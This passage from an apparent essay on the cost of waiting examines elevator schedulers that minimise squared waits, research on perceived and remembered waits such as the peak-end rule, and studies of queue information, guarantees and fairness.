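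Let W₁(s) be the expected remaining wait of one passenger when the car is in state s, and W₂(s) the expected square of that wait. From s the car moves to a next state s′ with probability p, which takes Δ seconds. The remaining wait is Δ plus whatever remains from s′, and squaring that sum gives

W₁(s) = Σ p × [Δ + W₁(s′)]

W₂(s) = Σ p × [Δ² + 2Δ × W₁(s′) + W₂(s′)]

where Σ adds up the possible next states. For car B, suppose it takes 5 seconds to reach the passenger on the way, and then 5 more with probability 3/4 or 65 more with probability 1/4. From the point where that passenger boards, W₁ is 20 and W₂ is 1,075. Five seconds earlier, W₁ is 25 and W₂ is 25 + 2 × 5 × 20 + 1,075 = 1,300, as before. The same expansion works for cubes and higher powers, and sums of powers can approximate any smooth cost curve, so the method doesn't commit anyone to the square.

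To test it, Brand and Nikovski compared two schedulers that differed only in whether they minimised the expected wait or its expected square. They simulated three buildings of 10, 15 and 20 floors, with four traffic patterns, three arrival rates and ten streams of passengers for each combination, or 360 hours per scheduler. The averages were:

| Scheduler minimises | Mean wait | Mean square | Variance | Waits over 60 seconds |
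|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wait | 24.78 s | 1,737 s² | 878 s² | 9.04% |
| Expected squared wait | 23.62 s | 1,273 s² | 589 s² | 7.77% |

(The mean square in each row exceeds the squared mean plus the variance because the table averages separate hours, some much busier than others.)

Squaring the waits made long waits rarer and also lowered the mean by about a second, although one might have expected a trade-off between the two. Perhaps cars that avoid risky trips are also better placed for the next call, a benefit that neither scheduler's objective included.

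The lower mean wait could by itself explain most of the reported drop in waits over a minute. Under the exponential distribution, a common model of random waits, the share of waits over 60 seconds is e^(−60/m) for a mean of m seconds. Lowering m from 24.78 to 23.62 would cut that share from 8.9% to 7.9%. The variance is better evidence that the waits became more even. It fell by a third, while under the exponential model it would have fallen by 9%. These comparisons are rough because the averages mix quiet hours with busy ones, but they suggest that much of the gain came from the very longest waits. The elevators were simulated, so the results can't show whether real passengers would have been happier.

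### Why a square?

Brand and Nikovski cite no measurements of dissatisfaction. They suggest that it might grow exponentially, or as the wait raised to some power greater than one, and the square is the easiest such power to compute. Umeda and colleagues appeal to what everyone feels. *Elevator Dispatching with Balanced Passenger Perception of Waiting* (Valk and Sirag, 2009), from the elevator company Otis, defines the perceived wait as a constant times the square of the expected wait, though it also allows for other functions. It presents the idea behind its scoring as a discovery but gives no data either.

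Valk and Sirag add a similar term for travel time to the squared wait, then square the total before summing over passengers. For someone with a negligible ride, doubling the wait therefore multiplies that passenger's score by 16. They defend the second square on grounds of fairness, as a way to equalise service between passengers, since 10² + 10² = 200 is less than 9² + 11² = 202. The first square is supposed to describe how long each passenger perceives the wait to be, but it is doubtful as such a description. Valk and Sirag say that long waits seem longer than they are, whereas people in the experiment by Shiomi and colleagues gave estimates shorter than the measured waits.

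The case for some convex curve is stronger than the case for the square in particular. Van Mieghem cites data showing that delay costs in the food industry rise more and more steeply, and notes that factories rush orders that have waited too long, which would make no sense if each day of delay cost the same. But these are costs to firms, which may lose a sale or pay a penalty, so they are weak evidence of how a minute on a landing feels. Van Mieghem also lists estimating the cost curves as future work.

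Engineers in other fields have assumed quite different shapes. In *Learning Automata Based Q-learning for Content Placement in Cooperative Caching* (2019), a learned controller for storing web content scores satisfaction as falling with the logarithm of the delay, so going from one second to two lowers it as much as going from ten to twenty. *JAUNT* (2025), a system that chooses tools for AI language models, assumes that sensitivity to delay gradually levels off. In both, dissatisfaction is a concave function of delay. *QoE-oriented Dependent Task Scheduling under Multi-dimensional QoS Constraints over Distributed Networks* (2023) uses an S-shaped penalty that climbs steeply around a deadline and then flattens, with a separate penalty for lateness.

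Applied to the four elevator passengers, these shapes lead to different choices. The last two rows of the table use the steepest possible S, a sudden step:

| Cost of waiting t seconds | Total for 20, 20, 20, 20 | Total for 4, 4, 4, 60 | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 80 | 72 | Lopsided |
| t² | 1,600 | 3,648 | Even |
| Natural logarithm of t | 12.0 | 8.3 | Lopsided |
| 1 point if t is over 30 | 0 | 1 | Even |
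| 1 point if t is over 10 | 4 | 1 | Lopsided |

The exact power hardly matters when the plans differ this much, because any power above about 1.15 favours the even plan. It matters more when the plans are closer. If the lopsided waits were 10, 10, 10 and 40 seconds, a square would still favour the even plan, but a power of 1.5 would favour the lopsided one. Crites and Barto trained their elevator controller on squared waits, so they had already made a choice of this kind when they set its reward, before training began.

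An S-shaped penalty creates a further problem for people who are already late. Beyond the steep part of the curve, another minute of waiting adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the scheduler gains more by serving someone who is about to miss the deadline than someone who has already missed it. That may be right for a man whose train has gone, but it is harder to defend for a caller who still needs an answer and whose only deadline is one a manager chose.

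Even if each person has a sharp deadline, the curve for a whole building need not be S-shaped or convex. Suppose everyone in the lobby has a train to catch, waiting matters only if it makes them miss it, and the time they have to spare is spread evenly between zero and two minutes. Each extra second of waiting, up to two minutes, then makes the same number of additional people miss their trains, so the average cost rises in a straight line. For waits in that range, a scheduler that can't tell who is in a hurry does best by minimising the mean wait. If most people instead have between 60 and 90 seconds to spare, the average cost is nearly flat for the first minute and then climbs steeply. The shape depends on how much time people in the building have to spare, which may differ between nine in the morning and three in the afternoon.

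## How long a wait seems and how it is remembered

The cost curves in the last section are all functions of the measured wait, which the people waiting seldom know. They have an impression of how long they waited and, later, a memory of how bad it was. Researchers have compared both with measured waits, though mostly outside elevator lobbies.

### In a bank and at bus stops

Katz and Martin (1989), in *Improving Customer Satisfaction Through the Management of Perceptions of Waiting*, timed the queue at a Bank of Boston branch with two video cameras, one where customers joined the line and one where they left it for a teller. Interviewers asked customers leaving the counter how long they thought they had queued, and noted what they looked like. At the end of each day, the researchers found the same people on the tape and measured their actual waits. Katz and Martin knew of no earlier study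 that had matched estimates to waits person by person. Others had compared people's estimates with the average wait over some period, which can differ greatly from an individual customer's wait.

The 277 customers in the analysis waited 4.2 minutes on average and thought they had waited 5.1. An article by Katz, Larson and Larson made these figures better known, and the Los Angeles Times repeated them in *‘Wait Watchers’ Trying to Take Stress Out of Standing in Line* (1991). The averages cover all three phases of the study, and in two of them the branch had put up either a news display or a clock showing the expected wait. The 116 customers in the phase with neither waited 3.6 minutes on average and thought they had waited 4.7.

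Katz and Martin describe customers' errors in estimating their waits as roughly normal, with a mean overestimate of just under one minute and a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes. On a normal curve with those values, more than a third of customers would have underestimated their wait.

People also answered in round numbers. A quarter of them said exactly five minutes. Those who had waited between three and six minutes often said five, and those who had waited between seven and twelve tended to say ten. If waits were evenly spread within each range and everyone rounded this way, the average answer would be half a minute too long in both ranges (5 instead of 4.5, and 10 instead of 9.5). Rounding might explain much of the overestimate, even if the waits felt no longer than they were.

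Few of these customers seem to have found the wait very stressful. On a scale from 1 for stressful to 10 for relaxing, 83% gave it a 5 or higher. They disagreed more about whether it was boring: 26% gave the lowest possible score for interest and 11% gave the highest, some of them because they enjoyed watching what went on in the bank. Longer waits, whether measured or perceived, were correlated with more stress and less satisfaction. Katz and Martin had begun from the premise that "perception is reality", but because measured and perceived waits rose and fell together, these correlations can't show which one customers were reacting to.

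Passengers' perceptions can also lag behind changes in the service. Katz and Martin describe an earlier study of Boston's Red Line subway by Barnett and Saponaro, who found that construction work had worsened riders' impressions of the trains although the trains still ran to their regular schedule. Riders sensed a decline quickly but were much slower to recognise that it had been corrected. Passengers may therefore take some time to notice when a controller shortens measured waits.

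Jones and Peppiatt (1996), in *Managing perceptions of waiting times in service queues*, compared actual with perceived waits for 100 people queueing in a small food shop. Such comparisons were still rare, and this was the first they knew of in Britain. They repeated the measurement on two further samples of 100 to test two of Maister's propositions about what makes a wait seem long, then discussed how managers might bring the perceived wait closer to the actual one.

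Fan, Guthrie and Levinson published a larger study in 2016, of 36 transit stops and stations around Minneapolis and St Paul. A recruiter asked passengers who had just boarded how long they had waited, and a colleague's video showed the actual time, according to *Transit shelters and other amenities affect perceived wait times*, from the University of Minnesota's Center for Transportation Studies. They surveyed more than 880 riders, most of whom had waited ten minutes or less. On the whole, riders overestimated their waits, by amounts that depended on the stop.

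*Transit Stop Environments and Waiting Time Perception* (Lagune-Reutler, Guthrie and colleagues, 2016) found that passengers who waited more than five minutes amid traffic or noticeable pollution overestimated their wait, while those who waited among dense, mature trees underestimated it. The study did not assign riders to stops at random, so the apparent effect of trees may partly reflect quieter neighbourhoods or less hurried passengers. Still, engineers evidently cannot multiply a measured wait by a fixed factor to get the perceived one.

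### Shorter estimates in an elevator

Participants in the elevator experiment by Shiomi et al. underestimated their waits on average, which goes against the usual finding more completely. Practice doesn't seem to explain this, since they underestimated by about the same amount in the first and second halves of the session.

The finding that perceived waits predicted stress better than measured ones rests on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises a model for fitting badly and for having more adjustable numbers. If k is how many adjustable numbers a model has, and L is the probability it gives to the observed ratings, then

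AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

and the lower score is better. The model with perceived waits scored 5,490 and the one with measured waits 5,768. If the two have the same k, the gap of 278 is a difference of 139 in ln L, or about 0.1 for each of the 1,416 usable waits. The perceived-wait model therefore gave a typical rating about 10% more probability than its rival did. Over so many waits this adds up to strong evidence that it fitted these ratings better, but its advantage on any single rating is small.

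The correlation between perceived wait and stress was only 0.18, which is not statistically significant. The significance levels that Shiomi et al. give for their correlations fit a sample of 30 participants, not 1,416 waits, so they seem to have correlated each participant's averages. On that reading, participants who generally gave longer estimates were not noticeably more stressed than the others, which would not contradict the finding that a given participant reported more stress on the trips that seemed longer to them. The correlation of 0.51 between measured and perceived waits would also be between participants' averages. Perceived waits therefore seem more reliable as a score for comparing one passenger's waits with each other than for comparing two passengers.

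Shiomi et al. also estimate that stress gets close to 5, the middle of their scale, after a minute, and suggest that most passengers feel stressed beyond that point. But an average of 5 doesn't show what most people feel, and on a scale where 0 is no stress, the midpoint doesn't mark where people start to feel stressed. They cite more direct evidence from a survey by the watchmaker Citizen, in which 66.5% of 400 people said they felt stressed if they had to wait more than a minute for an elevator.

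The paper is less clear about whether waiting or riding is worse. It concludes that waiting was more stressful, but its discussion says that stress rose faster with extra time in the car than with extra time in the lobby, perhaps because the car is cramped. Both can be true. With invented numbers, suppose stress is 2 + 0.05t after t seconds of waiting and 1 + 0.06t after t seconds of riding. After 30 seconds, stress is 3.5 for waiting and 2.8 for riding, although each further second of riding adds more.

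The equations in Shiomi et al. don't support the earlier finding that passengers would choose a longer ride over a longer wait, although the paper says they do. Given their slopes, moving ten seconds from the lobby to the car would reduce the stress of waiting by 0.5 but increase the stress of riding by 0.6. An engineer deciding whether a car should make an extra stop needs to know the effect of those ten seconds, which the average stress in each place doesn't show.

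The experiment has other limitations. It used one elevator in a four-storey building, so it provides little evidence about long waits in towers. All the participants were Japanese. Nobody told them not to count silently, and they had to deliberately let some elevators leave without them, which passengers seldom do.

### When people know they will be asked

When psychologists ask people to judge how long something lasted, they either tell them in advance that the question is coming (*prospective* timing) or surprise them with it afterwards (*retrospective* timing). Block, Hancock and Zakay (2010), in *Cognitive Load Affects Duration Judgments*, combined 117 experiments and found that a demanding task shortens prospective estimates and lengthens retrospective ones. Prospective estimates shrink because keeping track of time takes attention. Retrospective estimates probably grow because people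 work them out from memory, and a busy interval changes what they remember.

The participants in the elevator knew they would have to estimate every wait. The bus passengers presumably didn't, and neither did the bank customers, apart from any whom Katz and Martin had interviewed in an earlier phase. This difference might explain why the studies disagree, as Shiomi et al. suggest. They say that prospective estimates are shorter than retrospective ones, citing a 1985 experiment.

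Most of the evidence goes the other way. Block and Zakay (1997), in *Prospective and retrospective duration judgments*, reviewed 20 experiments and found that prospective estimates were longer and less variable than retrospective ones. Shiomi et al. mention this result earlier in their paper. If it applies to waiting, participants' advance knowledge should have lengthened their estimates, which makes the conflict with the bank and the bus stops harder to explain. Shiomi et al. also point out that their participants had little else to think about, but according to the later review, a light mental load should lengthen prospective estimates too.

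The explanation might still work if the participants were busier than that. They had to follow a list of floors, remember which cars to skip and get off in the right place, and after each ride they wrote down two durations and two stress ratings. These tasks may have distracted them from the time. Other possible explanations don't involve the timing method. Nobody in the experiment was late for anything. Also, the clock ran until the doors were fully open, so a participant who stopped counting when the doors began to move, despite the written instructions, would have slightly underestimated the length of every trip. A study that told only half the passengers in one lobby beforehand that they would be asked to estimate their wait would help to decide between these explanations.

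Ordinary waiting probably mixes the two kinds of timing. No one tells passengers in an office lobby to estimate their wait, but one who is afraid of missing a train will keep checking the time, while another may not think about the wait unless somebody asks.

### Adding up the discomfort

An estimate of how long a wait lasted doesn't measure how bad it was. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues Wakker and Sarin proposed a way to define such a measure. They returned to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's use of "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists had come to use the word for the weight that people give an outcome when they choose. To show that the two meanings can differ, the paper imagines a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he uses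 either toaster without preference, and nobody could learn from his choices that one of them hurts him.

Their basic quantity is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment, which people can report by moving a slider or answering a question every minute. For waits it is simpler to count discomfort. Let d(t) be the discomfort t minutes into a wait, with zero for a moment that is neither good nor bad. Kahneman and colleagues then make three assumptions about the whole experience. Adding a neutral stretch changes nothing. Making some moment better never makes the whole worse. And replacing one part with a better part always improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. They prove that these hold exactly when one can rank experiences by a sum over time, which for a wait of T minutes is

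D = ∫₀ᵀ v(d(t)) dt

The integral is the area under a graph of discomfort against time. The function v rescales the ratings, because a moment rated 8 may be more than twice as bad as one rated 4. If the ratings are already proportional to how bad each moment is, v is unnecessary.

D is one way of making the experienced cost of a wait precise, and it gives the squared waits of the last section a possible rationale. If discomfort stays at a constant level c, then D = cT, and each minute costs as much as the one before. If it climbs steadily, so that d(t) = kt, the area under the graph is a triangle and

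D = kT²/2

If people's discomfort at each moment grows in proportion to the time they have been waiting, a scheduler that minimises the mean squared wait also minimises their average total discomfort. If people instead settle into a wait and mind it less as it goes on, total discomfort is a concave function of the wait's length.

Some evidence from bus passengers points towards a concave curve. *Factors of Perceived Waiting Time and Implications on Passengers’ Satisfaction* reports that satisfaction fell steeply over the first few minutes of perceived waiting, then more gently, and turned negative at 7.87 minutes. But the passengers' scale stopped at −25, and any scale with a floor makes answers level off near it. The curve also uses perceived minutes, so an engineer would have to know how those relate to measured minutes before using it in a reward.

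### What people remember

People don't seem to add up an experience like this when they look back on it. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people short films without plots, some pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and some unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film came in a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. Viewers moved a slider to show how they felt as they watched, then rated the film afterwards. Their ratings closely followed the average of how they had felt at the most intense moment and at the end, a pattern now known as the peak-end rule. After allowing for that average, the researchers found that the film's length made almost no difference to the ratings, which they called duration neglect.

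Redelmeier and Kahneman found much the same in 1996 among patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. As Kahneman and colleagues recount, the patients rated their pain every minute. The procedure took 23 minutes on average. Its length varied greatly but had almost no correlation (0.03) with how bad patients later said it had been. The peak-end average had a correlation of 0.67 with those judgments.

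The rule implies that adding some mild discomfort to the end of a bad experience should improve the memory of it. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a second trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one. Of the 21 people whose pain had clearly eased during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose it.

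Unlike the bank customers, most participants judged the time correctly when asked how long the two trials had lasted. They knew one trial was longer and still remembered it as less unpleasant. A person can accurately perceive how long a wait lasted, while their memory of how unpleasant it was leaves out most of what happened.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried the same idea on 682 patients. For a random half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination ended. This was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before. The half who had the extra minute remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the other half did. The researchers hoped this would make people more willing to come back for another colonoscopy when they needed one.

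The same arithmetic can apply to a queue. Suppose a woman collects a prescription from a pharmacy on two days and rates her discomfort from 0 to 10 in each minute of waiting. On the first day the line hardly moves, and she gets more and more annoyed until she reaches the counter after six minutes. The second day starts the same way, but after six minutes a second pharmacist arrives, the line begins to move, and she reaches the counter four minutes later.

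| | Discomfort in each minute | Total | Average of peak and end | Average of all minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 29 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Second day | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 | 44 | 5 | 4.4 |

The second wait includes all the discomfort of the first, plus four more minutes. According to the peak-end rule, she will still remember the second wait as the better one.

She will also do so if she remembers the average minute, as the last column shows. This makes it hard to tell whether memory favours the peak and the end. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found that the peak-end average correlated with later judgments at 0.58, a strong relationship that still leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The plain average of all the moments predicted those judgments about as well. To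 distinguish the two rules, a researcher needs experiences for which they give different predictions. If the pharmacy customer's last four minutes had all rated 5, her peak-end average would be 6.5, better than on the first day, but her plain average would be 4.9, slightly worse.

Tully and Meyvis challenge the rule's claim about endings, arguing in the title of a 2016 paper cited by Alaybek and colleagues that endings are "not inherently over-weighted". Duration neglect is better supported, since Alaybek and colleagues found that duration had practically no effect.

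The bank customers who had waited longer were less satisfied, but this is compatible with duration neglect. If people get more annoyed as they wait, a longer wait has a worse peak and usually a worse end, so it leaves a worse memory even if its length plays no part. When discomfort rises steadily as kt over a wait of length T, the peak and the end are both kT, so remembered discomfort is proportional to T. In that case, a scheduler should minimise the mean wait to minimise remembered discomfort, and the mean squared wait to minimise total experienced discomfort. The bank's interviewers had also just asked customers how long they had waited, and Kahneman and colleagues note that people agree that duration matters once someone draws their attention to it.

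Kahneman and colleagues limit their claims to short episodes in which people are passive and feel only pleasant or only unpleasant things. Waiting for an elevator fits this description fairly well, but Scotty Davis's repeated calls to the Social Security Administration do not. Unlike a colonoscopy, a wait is also usually followed by something the person wanted. If the pharmacist is charming, it is unclear whether the customer's memory of the wait ends when she reaches the counter or when she leaves the shop. Dellaert and Kahn's *How Tolerable is Delay?* reports four computer-based experiments in which waiting for a website sometimes, but not always, worsened people's later opinion of the site.

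In a 1996 paper, Ziv Carmon and Kahneman applied the method to simulated queues, comparing how people felt from moment to moment with how they judged the queues afterwards. An engineer would want this comparison, although simulated queues leave out the consequences of being late. The paper seems never to have appeared in a journal, and *Experienced and Prospective Wait in Queues*, a recent study of how people behave in queues, still lists it as a working paper. The case for applying the peak-end rule to elevators and phone lines therefore rests largely on studies involving cold water, films and hospital patients.

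### The total or the memory

Kahneman and colleagues would say that the second day was not better for the pharmacy customer, even if she remembers it as better. Their reasoning is easiest to see in Fredrickson and Kahneman's example of a patient who has a painful injection every day. Nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the eighth and ninth. Anyone who accepts this is already adding up pain over time, and has no reason to treat minutes in a queue differently.

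They can also appeal to people's own judgment. When researchers describe a short painful trial alongside a longer one that includes all the same pain and more, people almost always prefer the short one. People go wrong when they have to compare two memories. On this view, those who chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial made a mistake they would have recognised if they had seen the two graphs.

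Someone who thinks memory should count can reply that the discomfort of a wait is over in minutes, while the memory may last for years and affect what the person does next. A man who remembers a government phone line with dread may not ring again when he needs to. But someone who counts only moment-by-moment experience can accept this too. Bad memories are themselves unpleasant moments, and Kahneman and colleagues allow an experience to include later episodes, such as the evenings spent showing slides of a safari. If an extra minute of mild discomfort brings a patient back for a test that finds a cancer early, that minute can also improve the lifetime total of experience. The two views differ only if a good memory has value beyond the moments a person spends enjoying it and the choices it leads to.

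People also disagree about whether the order of the moments in a wait matters. If D is right, a wait that starts badly and gets easier is exactly as bad as one with the same minutes in reverse, yet many people would prefer the one that gets easier. Kahneman and colleagues answer that any relief or dread should already appear in the ratings of the moments when people feel it. This will satisfy someone who likes improvement because it is pleasant, but not someone who thinks an experience that improves is better to have lived through, however it felt.

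Judging waits only by memory gives an awkward result for elevators. A woman who waits 30 seconds for a car twice a day will have forgotten nearly all of those waits by the weekend. If only memory counts, they hardly matter, and doubling their length would hardly matter either. Adding up how she feels during each wait handles her case better, but it still counts only feelings. Kahneman and colleagues say they aren't endorsing Bentham's view that pleasure and pain are all that matter. Their sum applies where someone has already decided that feelings are the right thing to judge by, and feelings would not cover everything a passenger loses by missing a train.

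They also suggest a way to estimate the total when nobody can ask people how they feel every minute. An interviewer can ask afterwards how long the experience lasted and, separately, how bad it was on average, then multiply the two answers. For an elevator or a phone line, the first number can often come from the log. Memory may still bias the second. If the pharmacy customer gave the average of her peak and end ratings when asked about the average minute, she would answer 8 for the first day and 5 for the second. Multiplying by the length of each wait gives 48 and 50, so the longer wait would still rank as worse, but by a much smaller margin than in the true totals of 29 and 44.

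## Uncertainty, information and fairness during a wait

In the pharmacy example, some minutes of waiting were much worse than others. Part of the difference depends on what people know about the wait, and part on whether they think someone is getting ahead of them. A record of start and end times shows neither.

### Maister's eight propositions

According to Maister, time seems to pass faster when people have something to do. Waits seem longer before service begins than afterwards, and longer to people who are anxious, alone or unsure when the wait will end. They also seem longer when nobody explains the delay or when the queue is unfair. Maister also proposes that people will wait longer for something they value more, and gives the example of a university rule of thumb that students wait ten minutes for a late assistant professor and twenty for a full professor. He offered all eight propositions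 as testable, and hoped that managers as well as academics would test them.

The evidence is strongest for uncertainty and unfairness, which have usually made waits worse in repeated studies. Explanations and an early start have good support, but from fewer studies. *A Video Method for Empirically Studying Wait-Perception Bias* (Seawright and Sampson, 2007) found that getting an explanation significantly changed how much people misjudged a wait, as Maister predicted. It made little difference whether the delay was attributed to a customer or the server.

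Findings on occupied time are mixed. The timing experiments in the last section support Maister's view for people who know they will have to estimate the wait. But *Waiting for service* (Durrande‐Moreau, 1999) reviewed 18 published studies and found that the actual wait and customers' expectations had significant effects, while the effects of customers' surroundings were disappointing. This should discourage anyone who hopes to repeat the success of the mirrors. The choice of distraction probably matters. Maister thought it should be worth having in itself and related to the service. His example is a sports team that played highlights of the last game to callers on hold, where one caller who reached the receptionist demanded to be put back on hold because a player was about to score.

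Maister's propositions about anxiety, company and the value of the service seem to be the least tested of his eight. He supports them mainly with everyday examples, and an experimenter can more easily put up a sign in a lobby than make someone anxious about catching a train.

Most of Maister's propositions are about how long a wait seems, but many of the tests measured people's satisfaction or whether they stayed. He may have been right about which waits are worse but wrong that they are worse because they seem longer.

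### Stress while the end is unknown

Osuna (1985), in *The psychological cost of waiting*, treated the length of a wait as a random quantity W, since the person waiting doesn't know it. A function H(W) gives the subjective cost of a wait of that length. It never falls as W grows, and it has an upper limit. The intensity of stress is the average of H(W) over the waits the person might be facing. Someone who has already waited t minutes can rule out every wait shorter than that, so the intensity becomes

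I(t) = E[H(W) | W > t]

where the bar means "given that". The psychological cost of a wait of length T is the stress that builds up over it:

A(T) = ∫₀ᵀ I(t) dt

Ruling out the short waits can only raise the average of those that remain, so I(t) never falls. Each further minute therefore adds at least as much stress as the one before. Uncertainty about when the wait will end is enough to make total stress a convex function of the waiting time, though not necessarily its square.

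Suppose a bus is equally likely to come after 2 minutes or after 10, and H is the total wait in minutes. For the first two minutes the intensity is 6, the average of 2 and 10. If no bus has come by then, the passenger knows the total wait will be 10 minutes, and the intensity jumps to 10. A passenger who waits 2 minutes accumulates 2 × 6 = 12 points of stress, and one who waits 10 minutes accumulates 2 × 6 + 8 × 10 = 92.

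Now suppose a sign gives the exact wait from the start. The lucky passenger's stress falls to 2 × 2 = 4, but the unlucky one's rises to 10 × 10 = 100. The average is 52 with or without the sign. For any waits, these two formulas give an average stress of E[W × H(W)] however much people know, as long as their beliefs are accurate.

To show that information helps on average, one therefore has to make a further assumption, such as that not knowing is unpleasant or that being able to plan is useful. Maister had both in mind. A patient who hears that the doctor is running thirty minutes late is annoyed at first and then accepts it, while one who hears that the doctor will be free "soon" stays nervous and doesn't dare leave the room.

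There is some evidence that not knowing is unpleasant in itself. Neuroscience News' *Uncertainty May Cause More Stress Than Inevitable Pain* describes an electric-shock experiment by de Berker and colleagues, in which people reported more stress, sweated more and had wider pupils when they were more uncertain. One of the researchers, Robb Rutledge, thought the same would probably apply to train delays, but a shock is a much nastier prospect than a delay.

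In *Chasing Tails*, Kagan, Hyndman and Davis (2026) studied waiting directly, using online experiments where participants' choices had real consequences for them. People avoided options with longer waits and options with more variable waits. They may therefore prefer a scheduler that makes waits more regular, even if the mean wait stays the same. The choices were about future waits, however, so they don't show how much worse an uncertain wait feels once it has started.

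In a visible queue, people learn more each time someone ahead of them reaches the counter. *An extension of Osuna's model to observable queues* (Koçaş, 2015) added this learning to Osuna's model. Kocas's earlier thesis, *On the psychological cost of waiting in queues*, found that frustration grows during long gaps between movements of the queue. The pattern of movement can also matter when the total wait is the same. In *How Observed Queue Length and Service Times Drive Queue Behavior*, people were more patient with a queue that moved quickly at first than with a shorter one that moved steadily, even if the first queue took longer overall. Queue length also influenced people when total waits were equal, but less so when they knew how long to expect.

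### Messages to people who are waiting

Callers to a call centre can't see the queue moving, so the centre has to describe it to them. *What to Tell Consumers in Waits of Different Lengths* (Hui and Tse, 1996) compared two kinds of delay announcement, the expected duration of the wait and the person's place in the queue. Neither had a significant effect in short waits. The duration message worked better in intermediate waits, and the queue message worked better in long ones.

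Hui and Tse also examined how the messages might improve people's opinion of the service. They found evidence that messages made the wait more acceptable and put people in a better mood, but no evidence that they made the wait seem shorter. An engineer who judged an announcement by how long the wait seemed could therefore conclude that it had failed when it had made the wait more bearable.

Munichor and Rafaeli, in *Numbers or Apologies?* (2007), tested queue messages on 123 people who called a university laboratory to sign up for experiments. A computer kept every caller on hold for up to 108 seconds. Some heard only piano music, while for others the music stopped three times for an apology or an update such as "You are third in line".

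| What callers heard | Share who hung up | Satisfaction of those who stayed and gave ratings (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Music only | 69.4% | 2.87 |
| Music and apologies | 66.7% | 2.58 |
| Music and queue position | 35.9% | 3.82 |

Telling callers their position in the queue roughly halved the share who hung up, while apologising made no significant difference. The groups were small, with 36 callers hearing only music and 39 hearing their position, so a rough 95% interval for the difference in hang-up rates runs from 12 to 55 percentage points. The satisfaction scores are less reliable, because people who hung up gave none and only eight callers rated the music.

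A second study avoided this problem by having 83 students wait through all 108 seconds of a simulated call, even if they pressed a key to hang up. Their sense of progress, rather than how long the wait seemed, accounted for the effect of the messages on their reactions. But in both studies the researchers deliberately chose low queue numbers to suggest that the end was near. A message such as "You are fortieth in line" is just as informative, but it might have made people give up.

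*Role of waiting in health care service quality* found that giving patients accurate information about their wait did not improve their ratings of the service. Emergency-room patients with minor conditions were told either nothing about the wait or that it would be about 35 minutes. The researcher mailed 399 surveys and got 171 back. Patients who thought they had received an estimate were more satisfied, whether or not they had.

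Believing that the staff had told them something may have reassured these patients. Or a good visit may have led patients to remember the staff as more informative. The estimate may also explain the null result. Thirty-five minutes was the median wait for such patients, so if that held during the study, about half of those who heard the estimate waited longer than the hospital had told them to expect.

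The medium of the message may also matter in elevators. Adachi and Kakio (2025), in *Human-facility interaction improving people's understanding of service robots and elevators*, tested voice and light signals at a hotel in Okinawa that is also a research site. Each of 31 paid participants boarded an elevator with a delivery robot four times, with voice, lights, both or neither. The voice said the robot would be getting in and asked passengers to board first. Strips of light beside the doors turned blue, then green, then red as boarding progressed.

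The voice shortened the perceived wait (p = 0.032) and the lights lengthened it (p = 0.019). Partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after setting aside the effects of the other factors, was 0.14 for the voice and 0.17 for the lights. The voice had much larger effects on how likeable, intelligent and safe the elevator and the robot seemed, with values from 0.44 to 0.64. The lights had no significant effect on any of these impressions.

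Adachi and Kakio suggest that the lights were unfamiliar and took effort to interpret, and that passengers missed them after stepping inside. Some participants never noticed them, which makes a real effect on perceived time harder to explain. Testing two factors on seven measures also created many chances for a false positive, and the two timing results are the most doubtful for this reason. Participants judged the time from the doors opening to the doors closing, about 42.5 seconds, while the robot entered, rather than the wait on the landing. A log of hall calls would have left out this period because it would have stopped timing when the doors opened.

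### When a promise is broken

A waiting-time guarantee goes further than an estimate because the firm commits to serving people within a set time and compensates them if it fails. Kumar, Kalwani and Dada studied the effect of such guarantees in *The Impact of Waiting Time Guarantees on Customers' Waiting Experiences* (1997). Participants watched an animated queue on a computer, with one figure representing them, and reported their satisfaction at several points.

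In the model behind the experiments, people arrive with a guess about the wait, based on the length of the queue and how long they think each customer will take. They revise the guess as they watch others being served, and their satisfaction depends on the gap between the old guess and the new one. In the experiments, when service was faster than expected, satisfaction rose throughout the wait, and a guarantee raised it further. When service was slower, satisfaction typically fell at first and recovered towards the end. The guarantee helped early on, but its benefit faded, and by the end people with a broken guarantee were less satisfied than people who had never had one.

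So whether a guarantee is worth offering depends on how often the firm can keep it. Suppose a kept guarantee raises satisfaction at the end of the wait by g and a broken one lowers it by b. If the firm keeps a share p of its guarantees, they help on average only when

p × g > (1 − p) × b

If a broken guarantee does three times as much harm as a kept one does good, the firm must keep more than three-quarters of them for the guarantees to do more good than harm. An engineer could do this by quoting a time so long that the system almost never exceeds it. According to Maister, some restaurants do this, and guests are pleased to sit down early. But a padded estimate is less accurate, and it may drive away people who would have stayed if they had been told the true figure.

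The broken guarantees also affected people's experience of the wait differently from their memory of it. The promise made them feel better for part of the wait but worse at the end. A manager who surveys customers only as they leave would record their dissatisfaction but miss the earlier benefit.

### Being overtaken

In his 1987 paper on queues, Larson calls it a slip when someone who arrived after you is served before you, and a skip when you are served before someone who arrived earlier. Every slip for one person is a skip for another, but Larson told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the annoyance and the pleasure don't cancel out, because customers tend to remember slips and forget skips.

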